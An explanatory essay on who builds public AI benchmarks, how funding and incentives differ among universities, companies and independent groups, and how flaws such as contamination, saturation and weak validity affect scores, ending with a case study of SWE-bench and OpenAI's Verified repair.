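# Who makes public AI benchmarks: universities, independent groups and companies, and the incentives on each

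## What public AI benchmarks are and why universities make them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. It is public if anyone may see and use the results and, usually, the tasks. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and lawmakers have started to rely on them. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Universities made many of the tests that became standards in the 2010s, but companies now write a growing share. It is unclear whether universities and independent groups can keep making and maintaining such tests, who would pay for the work, and how each source of money affects the results.

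Besides universities and governments, three kinds of organisation are involved in public benchmarks. A model developer is a company or group that trains the AI models being tested, such as OpenAI or Google. An independent evaluator tests models but neither builds them nor belongs to a company that does. A data supplier sells model developers training or test data that people have written or checked, so when it publishes a benchmark, it is ranking its own customers.

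### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, by the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), treats a benchmark as a measuring instrument with four components: a problem to solve, a dataset split into a training part and an evaluation part, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Most tests for today's language models have no training part, because developers train those models on general text rather than for one task. These tests consist of tasks, an answer key, a scoring rule, and a claim about which ability the test measures.

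Suppose a university group writes five multiple-choice questions and says they measure knowledge of pharmacology. The answer key is B, D, A, C, A, and a model answers B, D, A, C, C. The score is the fraction of answers that match the key, so the model gets 4/5, or 80%. A second model that misses just one more question gets 60% and ranks 20 points below the first.

The score on those five questions is useful mainly as an estimate of how the model would do, on average, across all questions of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are enough to justify this estimate: the test questions are independent of the model (so its developer has not trained on them), they are drawn at random from the wider population of questions, and there are enough of them. More questions reduce the margin of error, which at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) for a model that gets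 a share p of n questions right. At 80% correct, the margin is roughly 8 percentage points either way with 100 questions, and about 0.7 points with the 14,042 questions in MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects and was for years one of the most quoted tests of language models.

Machine learning researcher Moritz Hardt writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that models' accuracy scores change from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but their ranking stays surprisingly stable. On this view, a benchmark's ranking is more dependable than even a precise score. Hardt adds that rankings are less stable in benchmarks that combine many tasks, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

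### How scores mislead

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. It breaks the independence condition, and it is hard to avoid when developers train on text from the web, which includes public benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. The model regularly solved easy problems that had appeared before 5 September 2021 but none of the later ones, which suggests that it had memorised the earlier answers. Hardt describes a milder problem, in which no questions leak but one model has been trained on more material like the test. That model can outscore a stronger one, much as a weaker student can by cramming. Hardt proposes giving every model the same practice material before the test.

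The more common defence is held-out questions, which the maker keeps secret so that developers cannot train models on them. But outsiders cannot check secret questions for mistakes, someone has to run the test on every new model, and everybody has to trust whoever holds the questions.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. For some years, researchers tested new methods on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The best methods now read about 99.87% of the digits correctly, and Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the benchmark as essentially solved. A saturated benchmark needs a harder successor, so people have to keep making new ones.

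Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The review by Eriksson and colleagues describes a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy. Many of the positive images showed a chest drain, which is the treatment for a collapsed lung, and the model had learned to detect the drain. When researchers removed those images, its performance fell by more than 20%. Finding the fault required someone who knew what the images showed, and such expertise is expensive. Testing the model on more images of the same kind would not have exposed the fault.

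### Who paid for the early tests

*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces the habit of sharing test data to a company laboratory, Bell Labs, around 1960. Two researchers there, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then scanned the resulting 1,800 characters onto punch cards. Until then, each laboratory had tested its own character-reading method on its own data. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method on hand-printed characters, but Highleyman and Kamentsky got 19.6% when they repeated it on their data. Other laboratories asked for copies, and Highleyman offered to post the cards to anyone for the cost of copying and shipping. Bledsoe then developed a method on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on the other ten, which was probably the first recorded split between training and test data. Highleyman never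 meant the set as a standard and warned that a proper one should be "certainly more complete than this data of mine".

The US government formalised the habit. In the 1960s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, gave AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. The results were disappointing, and funding largely stopped in the 1970s. When DARPA returned to the field in 1986, its programme manager Charles Wayne introduced what people now call the common task method, or Common Task Framework. DARPA defined a narrow task and a numerical measure of success, and every team worked from the same data. A separate public body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), prepared the test data and scored each team on examples it had not seen.

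DARPA liked the evaluations because it no longer had to take a laboratory's word for its own progress. Researchers were less pleased, and one compared the regime to being back in first grade. Some laboratories still took part without DARPA money, to see how their systems compared. The arrangement was well suited to producing trustworthy scores, because the funder and the grader were both public organisations and neither had a competing system. It also depended on continued government funding, which some governments are again providing.

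Netflix, then a DVD rental company, ran the next famous contest. In 2006 it released 100 million film ratings from about 480,000 customers and offered $1 million for a method that predicted ratings 10% better than its own. It kept one test set private to stop contestants from tailoring their models to it. A team led by AT&T researchers won in 2009, but Netflix never used the winning system, which combined 104 algorithms. The system needed too much engineering work, and Netflix had meanwhile moved to streaming, where it could see what customers did and had less need of their ratings.

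University datasets came next. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, began at Princeton and moved to Stanford. GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, came largely from New York University and the University of Washington. A group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, released MMLU in 2020. Hardt writes that ImageNet supported nearly a decade of steady improvement in image recognition, under fierce competition. Universities largely paid for this work through salaries, student stipends and research grants meant for producing research. Usually nobody took on the role that NIST had played. Hardt observes that machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet for everyone to use, although under statistical theory a test set should be locked away.

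### What a benchmark earns an academic

Academics make benchmarks partly because they can still afford to. Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. A professor with four students cannot train a model to compete with those, but they can write a test on which every developer ends up reporting results. Few other academic projects have as much reach for the money.

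The first reward for making a benchmark is a paper, but for a long time such papers were hard to publish. Machine learning researchers have traditionally valued work on data much less than work on models. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) summarises a study by Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) that described "data cascades", in which undervalued data work leads to failures later, when the models are in use. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, Vanschoren and Yeung reported that fewer than five accepted papers a year at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had proposed new datasets. They blamed this partly on reviewing rules written for papers about algorithms, and set up a separate track with its own criteria.

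The track drew 484 submissions in its first year and accepted 174, according to Vanschoren and Yeung's *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) reports 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. In 2024 the track accepted 25.3% of papers, about the same as the main conference's 25.8%. Its papers have also appeared in the main proceedings since 2022, according to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks* page, so a benchmark paper now looks like any other NeurIPS paper on a CV, which matters a good deal to students about to look for a job.

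Citations may follow, but most benchmarks never catch on. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey of 3,765 benchmarks in which only a small minority reached wide use. Reputation seems to help. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 safety benchmarks for language models and found a correlation of 0.71 between the rate at which a benchmark gathered citations and its most prominent author's h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers a person has. The paper cautions that prominent authors may also do better work. When a benchmark does become a standard, every later paper that reports a score on it is likely to cite the original, and a researcher can build a career on those citations.

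A benchmark still needs work after publication, but its makers get less in return for it. Errors in the answer key, for example, still have to be found and fixed. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 check of MMLU, four years after its release, which put the share of faulty questions at 6.49% overall and 57% among the virology questions it analysed. Finding such faults takes experts many hours. Fixing them makes new scores incomparable with old ones, which annoys people who have published old scores, and whoever does the fixing gets little credit.

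Chu and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on how well benchmarks are maintained. Only 39% of the 31 benchmarks they studied came with code that ran without modification, and two common faults were mismatched software versions and file paths that did not exist. Benchmarks with code that worked as supplied gathered more citations than those with no accessible code. But no measure of maintenance, such as how often researchers updated the code or how fast they answered questions, correlated significantly with citations. Researchers who made benchmarks were more active in maintaining their code than those who wrote other papers on the same topics, though they do not appear to gain anything from it. The sample is small and comes from one part of the field, and a correlation cannot show what motivates anyone.

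Other fields have the same problem. In software engineering, *From Papers to Progress* (2026) describes journals, hiring committees and funders that reward novelty, so time spent on replication or shared tools may not count toward promotion.

The doctoral students who write a benchmark's code and recruit its question writers also graduate and leave after a few years, often for jobs at model developers, and the students who follow them need to publish papers of their own. When NeurIPS founded the track, it made authors responsible for maintaining their datasets, but Vanschoren and Yeung did not name a source of funding for this work.

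Makers get the least reward for retiring a benchmark. San Joaquin and colleagues note that makers may resist doing so to protect their earlier work and their reputation, and that some abandoned benchmarks are still in use but have no one left to issue a retirement notice.

NeurIPS has tried to shift these rewards. For 2026 it renamed the track Evaluations & Datasets and invited papers that audit, criticise or refine existing benchmarks, with no need to introduce a new model or beat an old result. It also now requires long-term hosting and machine-readable documentation for new datasets, and working code at submission for benchmark suites. Review is double-blind by default, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. These rules should reduce the number of tests that are already broken when released, but they do little for a test that breaks three years later. The track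 had accepted audits of existing datasets from the start, yet by NeurIPS's count 84% of the papers accepted in 2025 still introduced new datasets. Studies that re-run other people's work got an official NeurIPS track in 2026, which accepted 16 papers according to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) page, compared with about 460 accepted by the benchmark track in 2024.

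### What a company gains

Eriksson and colleagues see a gap between academics, who depend on publishing quickly and often care most about methods, and companies, which use benchmarks for economic ends. One of those ends is control over what counts as progress. Once a test becomes a standard, researchers elsewhere work on the problem it sets. Netflix offered a $1 million prize for work on film recommendations and drew more than 50,000 participants from 186 countries, which comes to about $20 per person.

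Publicity is another incentive for companies. When Google launched its Gemini models in 2023, it reported results on more than 50 benchmarks, claimed the best score yet on 30, and said Gemini had outperformed human experts on MMLU. Orr and Kang regard such comparisons largely as marketing, and Hardt notes that chief executives recite MMLU scores to shareholders. Companies can advertise with tests written by outsiders, as Google did with MMLU, but a company that writes its own test also chooses the tasks, the scoring rule and the release date. San Joaquin and colleagues add that developers have little reason to retire a benchmark on which their models lead.

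A company may also want a test that fits its product. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026), a proposal for regional benchmarks, tells businesses that a firm that releases an internal benchmark learns which AI systems do best at the tasks it cares about. There is nothing wrong with that motive, and the public gets a test it would not otherwise have had. The Netflix contest, for example, had real data and a private test set, which many academic benchmarks could not offer. But companies tend to write tests for tasks that make money, so the danger is that other tasks are left out.

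### Three questions to ask of any benchmark

The same questions are useful for assessing any benchmark, whoever made it. Who pays for it, and does the payer have a model in the ranking? Who controls the test questions, especially the held-out ones, and could therefore train a model on them or choose them to suit a product? After the launch, who corrects the answer key, runs new models and withdraws the test when it saturates?

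In the common task method, DARPA paid and NIST controlled the test. Netflix paid for its own competition, controlled the test, and stopped when it had a winner. For a typical university benchmark, a research grant provides the money and the researchers control the questions, but there is often no good answer to who will maintain the benchmark. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026), which proposes regional benchmarks, also finds "no shared answer yet" on who maintains the tests and who pays for the computing.

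## Who writes the benchmarks that companies report, and how well they are made

Developers usually announce a new model with a selection of benchmark scores. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark cited in the announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Seven of the developers are American or European (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI), and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). Of the 139 releases, 112 cited at least one benchmark, and together they cited 231 different ones. The researchers then looked up the paper behind each benchmark and sorted its authors by employer.

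Companies employed 43.9% of the authors and universities 39.0%. For benchmarks that came out in 2025 the gap is wider, and it is widest for the new benchmarks that Western developers cited:

| Benchmarks cited by | Industry authors, all benchmarks | Academic authors, all benchmarks | Industry authors, 2025 benchmarks | Academic authors, 2025 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 developers | 43.9% | 39.0% | 49.3% | 33.0% |
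| Western developers | 52.3% | 38.2% | 64.5% | 27.9% |
| Chinese developers | 42.6% | 42.8% | 46.2% | 45.4% |

Non-profits employed another 10.1% of all authors. Governments employed only 0.4%, though DARPA and NIST once ran the field's evaluations.

Baack and colleagues also found that developers had made or helped make 36 of the 231 benchmarks on which they reported their own models, with OpenAI alone responsible for ten. Of those 36, 19 came out in 2025. Since about 65 of the 231 benchmarks date from that year, developers made or helped make roughly 29% of the new benchmarks they cited, compared with about 10% of the older ones.

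### Problems with the count

The percentages are shares of authors, so a benchmark with many authors counts for more than one with few. A company report with 100 authors counts as much as 20 university papers with five authors each. The count covers only about 2,440 authors, an average of between ten and eleven per benchmark, while Humanity's Last Exam alone has hundreds. Baack and colleagues do not explain how they handled such long author lists. Their data is public, so anyone could repeat the count and give each benchmark equal weight.

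The rows of the table are also not quite comparable. The figures for all developers include authors whose employer was unclear (9.6% of 2025 benchmark authors) and a few who worked independently. The Western and Chinese figures exclude both groups. Without these groups, the overall split for 2025 benchmarks is about 55% industry and 37% academia, and the industry share for Western developers is about 9 points above the overall share, compared with 15 points in the published figures.

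Of the 198 authors with several affiliations, about 46 were affiliated with both a university and a company. The non-profit category includes the Allen Institute for AI, which trains models and so isn't an independent evaluator.

A more serious problem is that the data covers a single year. Baack and colleagues write that benchmarks come increasingly from industry, but acknowledge that one year of announcements can't show a trend. The older benchmarks in the sample are the ones that developers still cited in 2025. Companies' new tests have had no time to fall out of use, and many may be gone from announcements within a year or two. If companies abandon their own tests faster than other people's, the sample would show more company authors among recent benchmarks even if companies' share of new benchmarks had not changed.

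Baack and colleagues misdate at least one benchmark. They treat SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, as a 2025 benchmark and call it by far the most widely adopted of that year, but OpenAI released it in August 2024. Correcting the date of one benchmark out of 65 would probably change the author shares very little.

Finally, the sample includes only benchmarks that developers chose to advertise. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the longer technical documents where developers usually report safety results, and none of the 231 benchmarks tests for bias or safety. Most of the benchmarks, 146, appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared with only one model.

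Even with these limitations, the finding that companies write a large share of the tests they advertise still holds. The count of self-made benchmarks supports the same conclusion as the author shares, and it doesn't depend on the length of author lists. It is plausible that the share is rising, but confirming this would take a second year of data.

### The most popular tests

Because so many of the 231 benchmarks are obscure, it makes sense to look separately at the ones that most developers use. Baack and colleagues ranked benchmarks by the square root of the number of developers citing a test times the number of models they cited it for. A test that five developers cite for 20 models gets √(5 × 20) = 10, while a test that one developer cites for 25 models gets only 5. This keeps a developer that releases many models from pushing its favourite test to the top. The 15 most popular benchmarks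 of 2025, with their makers, were:

| Rank | Benchmark | Content | Main makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AIME 2025 | School mathematics contest | Mathematical Association of America |
| 2 | GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | New York University |
| 3 | LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | UC Berkeley, MIT, Cornell |
| 4 | MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | University of Waterloo |
| 5 | AIME 2024 | School mathematics contest | Mathematical Association of America |
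| 6 | MMMU | College-level questions with images | University of Waterloo, Ohio State University |
| 7 | SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | OpenAI, from a Princeton test |
| 8 | SimpleQA | Short factual questions | OpenAI |
| 9 | Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI |
| 10 | MMLU | Exam in 57 subjects | UC Berkeley |
| 11 (tie) | MATH | Competition mathematics | UC Berkeley |
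| 11 (tie) | MMMLU | MMLU in other languages | OpenAI, from the Berkeley test |
| 13 (tie) | Aider Polyglot | Code editing in several languages | Aider, an open-source project |
| 13 (tie) | IF-Eval | Following precise instructions | Google |
| 15 | HMMT 2025 | School mathematics contest | Students at Harvard and MIT |

University researchers made six of the 15 benchmarks. OpenAI built two more, SWE-bench Verified and MMMLU, from university tests. Model developers wrote only two from scratch, SimpleQA and IF-Eval. The two most popular tests among closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, were GPQA Diamond and MMMU, both from universities. Universities make more of the widely used tests, even though companies employ more of the researchers who wrote the 231 benchmarks overall.

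That lead may not last, since none of the six university tests is newer than 2024, and MMLU dates from 2020. The only tests in the top 15 from 2025 are two school contests and Humanity's Last Exam, which a non-profit made with a data supplier. But new tests take time to spread, so a university benchmark from 2025 could still climb the ranking.

Three of the top 15 benchmarks are contests that people wrote for teenagers, not to test AI. They suit developers because new questions come out every year, so a model can be tested before the answers spread across the web, and because developers pay nothing for the writing. But AIME 2025, the most popular benchmark of the year, has only 30 questions. By the sampling error formula given earlier, a model that gets 80% of them right has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so a five-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than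 another.

A university that makes a popular test has little control over how companies use it. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that cited it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai presented it as a test of reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases. Criticism also seems to have little effect, since more than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after a published critique of its answers in July 2025.

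### How the influence became concentrated

AI research began moving to companies well before 2025. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, found that companies had pulled ahead in computing power, data and skilled staff. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. In 2021, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. Companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI that year, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion.

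Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson counted who built the best-scoring model on 20 benchmarks. Companies, alone or with universities, held the lead 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. Eastwood's summary for MIT's business school, *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, misreported the 91% as the share of leading benchmarks that come from industry, and people sometimes wrongly cite the article as evidence on who writes benchmarks. Many of the 20 benchmarks, ImageNet among them, came from universities.

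A newer count, *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), found a similar pattern on a single test. SWE-bench Verified started at a university, but 65% of those submitting results to it came from industry. Small, medium and large companies all had entries that solved more than 73% of the tasks, and the median academic result was notably lower.

The best older evidence on who makes benchmarks comes from *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021). The paper used Papers With Code, a catalogue of machine learning papers and datasets created by Facebook researchers, to trace 43,140 uses of 1,933 datasets to the institution of each dataset's last author. Twelve well-funded institutions, only some of them companies, accounted for more than half of all uses.

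Koch and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If x₁, …, xₙ are the numbers of times that researchers used each of n datasets, and x̄ is their average, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄),

which they multiplied by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. With four datasets used 37, 1, 1 and 1 times, it is 0.9. Across institutions, the coefficient rose above 0.80 in the last years of the study, which ended in 2020. Within individual research topics such as face recognition, the median for datasets had reached 0.60 by 2020. Language processing was a partial exception, with more new datasets and a weaker trend towards concentration.

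Koch and colleagues note that concentration lets researchers compare methods on a shared dataset, and lets poorer institutions join in when a rich one pays for the data. But it also gives a few organisations influence over what everyone else works on. Of the eight leading face recognition datasets, four had been funded exclusively by companies, the US military or the Chinese government, and one of these, MS-Celeb-1M, was later withdrawn in a controversy over privacy. Koch and colleagues doubted that rewarding dataset work, as the NeurIPS track does, would be enough to spread this influence, and wanted substantial funding for researchers at less wealthy institutions.

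More recent figures suggest that influence is still concentrated, though they rest on weaker data. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, studied a public registry of language model benchmarks that the company Evidently AI maintains. They scored each benchmark's influence as log(1 + c) + 0.25 log(1 + s), where c is its number of citations and s is the number of users who have starred its code on GitHub, and divided the score equally among the institutions behind it. The resulting Gini coefficient was 0.89, on a scale from 0 (all institutions have equal influence) to 1 (one institution has all of it). Three countries produced 83% of the benchmark output.

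The 0.89 figure and the earlier 0.80 do not show that concentration has grown, because one measures uses and the other a mixture of citations and stars. Cebrian and colleagues got affiliations by giving a language model each paper's title, its year and an author's name, and asking where that person worked, rather than taking them from the papers. They also did not merge different names for the same institution. The country figure is probably more reliable than the institution figure, since a model that gets someone's university wrong may still get the country right.

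Very few new tests become influential. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) used a language model to pick out papers whose main contribution was a benchmark, an evaluation dataset or a test environment, and found 6,181. Only 166 benchmarks had results from at least two of five leading AI companies. Some of the 166 may have no paper among the 6,181, but the ratio of about 37 to 1 roughly indicates how unlikely a university group is to write a benchmark that these companies widely use.

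Companies also report somewhat different kinds of benchmarks from those that researchers publish. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) compared 43 families of benchmarks in reports by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba with 360 benchmark papers from 2024 to 2026. The mix of kinds, such as task-based or interactive tests, differed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.029). The comparison covers the benchmarks companies report, whoever made them, and does not assess their quality.

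### Whether academic tests are better made

University tests might be better made, since academics have no model to sell and their papers go through peer review. The largest check of such papers, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), examines how well language model benchmarks establish construct validity. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts read those, kept 445, and answered a fixed set of questions about what each benchmark claimed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what conclusions its creators drew.

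Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the ability they were testing, but around half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% gave evidence that the test measured what it was meant to measure. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so most readers could not tell whether one model's lead over another was real or due to chance.

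Benchmark makers often chose tasks for convenience. Around 43% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, and 38% drew on human exams or other existing sources. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIME, an exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would be a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

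When two of the review's experts read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review's individual percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but this does little to weaken its overall finding that faults are common in peer-reviewed benchmarks.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier assessment, covered fewer tests in more practical detail. The team interviewed more than 20 policymakers, researchers, and makers and users of models and benchmarks, and drew up 46 criteria for a good benchmark. The criteria cover design (are subject experts involved?), implementation (is the code available?), documentation (are the test's limitations discussed?) and maintenance (can users report problems?). At least two team members scored each of 24 benchmarks, giving 15 points for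 a criterion it fully met, 10 for one it partly met, 5 for one its makers only mentioned and 0 otherwise. The team considered an average of 10 reasonably good.

The benchmarks averaged 10.7 for design, 10.1 for documentation and 9.7 for maintenance, but only 6.1 for implementation. The makers of 17 of the 24 benchmarks supplied no easy way to reproduce their published results, and the makers of another four supplied one for only some results. The makers of 14 had neither run the same model several times nor reported any measure of uncertainty.

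MMLU had the lowest overall score, 5.5, while GPQA got 11.0. University groups made both, and developers routinely report them side by side. Scores vary widely within academia, so a test's university origin is not much of a guide to its quality.

Neither review compares academic benchmarks with company ones. Bean and colleagues report combined results for all 445 papers. They covered only conference papers, and they warn that this misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Their sample is not purely academic either, since company researchers co-author many papers at these conferences (38% at leading AI conferences in 2020, by the count in *Science*). Reuel and colleagues divide their 24 benchmarks into two groups by the kind of AI system tested, and find no significant difference between the groups.

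Neither review therefore shows that universities make better tests than companies, or the reverse. Bean and colleagues examine one benchmark in detail, OpenAI's GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid. They praise its clear definition and newly written questions, but fault it for having no held-out questions and no analysis of the errors that models make. In the other review, a famous university test came last. These two cases are enough to reject a simple rule that university tests are better, but not to show that company tests are.

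Sorting the BetterBench scores by maker would not show who makes better benchmarks either, even if many more benchmarks were scored. Benchmarks earn points for acceptance at a peer-reviewed venue, which academics seek anyway and companies often skip. They also earn points for open data and code, so makers who keep questions secret to prevent contamination lose points. All criteria carry equal weight, so comments in the code count as much as the involvement of subject experts. Reuel and colleagues did not try to judge whether each test measures what it is supposed to measure, because that would take specialists in every subject.

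A fair comparison would match university and company tests by subject, age and budget. Outside specialists would then check a random sample of questions from each without knowing who wrote them. Companies would have to give the specialists access to their unpublished tests, and someone would have to pay for the work.

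## SWE-bench: a student project that became an industry standard

SWE-bench is a university benchmark that tests whether a model can fix real faults in real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced it in *SWE-bench* (2023) as a harder alternative to the coding tests of the time, which mostly asked for a few self-contained lines. Six of the seven authors were at Princeton. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it ranks, has twice paid outside specialists to check it. The best model in the 2023 paper solved 1.96% of the tasks. By early 2026 the best score on a repaired version was 80.9%, and OpenAI was telling other developers to stop using it.

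### From a bug report to a score

Most open-source projects keep their code in a repository on the website GitHub. Users report faults there by filing issues. Someone then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Many pull requests also add tests, small programs that check whether the code works. A merged fix can therefore provide a benchmark task with its question (the issue), its answer (the change) and a way to mark other answers (the tests).

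Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged and that both resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests for each one before and after applying the fix, and kept it only if the software installed properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from the web framework Django.

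One SWE-bench task comes from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation. A user had reported that Sphinx formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. The model receives this report and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. SWE-Llama, a model that the Princeton group had trained for such tasks, found the right function but rewrote it as if the setting were always on. The grading program then installed the old version of Sphinx, added the tests from the real fix, applied the model's change and ran the tests. One test failed because the documentation came out wrong with the setting off.

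SWE-Llama got no credit for this task because a model has to pass every test. Some of the tests failed before the real fix. Others passed all along, and they check that the model's change didn't break anything. The benchmark score is the share of tasks solved. Claude 2, an Anthropic model, solved 45 tasks, for a score of 1.96%.

### Why a university could afford it

Open-source programmers had already written the questions, answers and tests, and the grading was automated, so Jimenez and colleagues hired nobody to write or check the tasks. Most of the manual work was setting up an environment for each release of each project so that the old code would still run. Running the models was harder to afford, so the group tested GPT-4 on only a random quarter of the tasks.

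The paper credits a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and a research award from the software company Oracle. The NSF grant is probably the CAREER award that Karthik Narasimhan, the paper's last author, won in 2023. Such awards are worth about $600,000 over five years, according to *Danqi Chen and Karthik Narasimhan, experts in natural language processing, receive NSF CAREER awards* (Waters, 2023). Waters describes a project on models that learn from written knowledge, so if this is the right grant, SWE-bench was a by-product of funding for other research. The description does not mention maintaining a benchmark.

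Running the tests with and without the original fix shows that the original fix passes, but not that a different correct fix would pass too. Maintainers write tests for their own change and have no reason to allow for other solutions. Finding tests that reject correct fixes requires a programmer to read each task, an expense the Princeton group had avoided.

### OpenAI's repair

Developers took up SWE-bench quickly. By August 2024 the best agents, programs that let a model read and edit code over many steps, solved 20% of the tasks. OpenAI was using the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities in its models, and found that some tasks were close to impossible. In one, a user had complained that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out, and their test required a warning in their exact words, which a model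 that saw only the complaint could not have guessed.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company repaired the benchmark. It had 93 professional developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each. They rated each task from 0 to 3 for two possible faults, a vague problem description and tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer rated either fault 2 or higher, or flagged another major problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, 68.3% of the tasks failed the screening, leaving about 540. OpenAI kept 500 of these, including as many of the hardest as it could.

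Under this strict rule, one reviewer's objection was enough to discard a task. If each of the three reviewers wrongly objected to 10% of the sound tasks, independently of the others, the rule would discard 27% of the sound tasks (1 − 0.9³). OpenAI accepted that it had probably discarded good tasks in order to be surer of the rest.

The announcement gives no cost, but reviewing each of 1,699 tasks three times takes 5,097 reviews. If each review took half an hour and reviewers earned $60 an hour, which is my guess, the total would be roughly $150,000, or a quarter of a five-year CAREER award. A university group seems unlikely to spend that much to correct a test it had already published.

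OpenAI had both a safety and a commercial interest in the result. A test that understates a model's abilities could hide a dangerous one, and it also makes the model look worse to customers. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the repaired test, compared with 16% on the original. OpenAI published results for GPT-4o with several agents but none for competitors' models, so the announcement doesn't show whether their scores rose as much.

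There is little sign that OpenAI biased the test towards its own model. Jimenez and Yang helped with the repair and are among its authors. OpenAI published the reviewers' ratings and instructions, so anyone can check which tasks the rule removed. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as they should if the repair removed impossible tasks and not merely hard ones.

A subtler bias is more plausible. The screening mainly looked for tests that would reject correct solutions, which lowers a model's score. Tests can also be too lenient and accept bad code, which raises the score. Reviewers could report this in a comment, but OpenAI did not have them rate it. A company ranked on a test has much more reason to pay for finding errors that lower its score than errors that raise it.

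### Keeping the test running

The 2023 paper presented SWE-bench as easy to refresh because the team could keep adding issues newer than any model's training data through a largely automatic collection process. But the SWE-bench site still lists 2,294 tasks for the original benchmark, the same number as in 2023. The team has instead built new test sets, including one with 300 tasks in nine programming languages and one with 480 tasks that involve images. It has also made new benchmarks, such as CodeClash (November 2025) and ProgramBench (May 2026), in which models write whole programs from scratch. This pattern fits the incentives on academics, who get credit for new work but little for upkeep.

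Yang seems to have been moving from Princeton to Stanford when the original paper came out, since it lists him at Princeton but gives a Stanford e-mail address for him. But he and Jimenez were still working on SWE-bench a year later, when OpenAI repaired it, and the team built new grading software with OpenAI that made the test easier to run.

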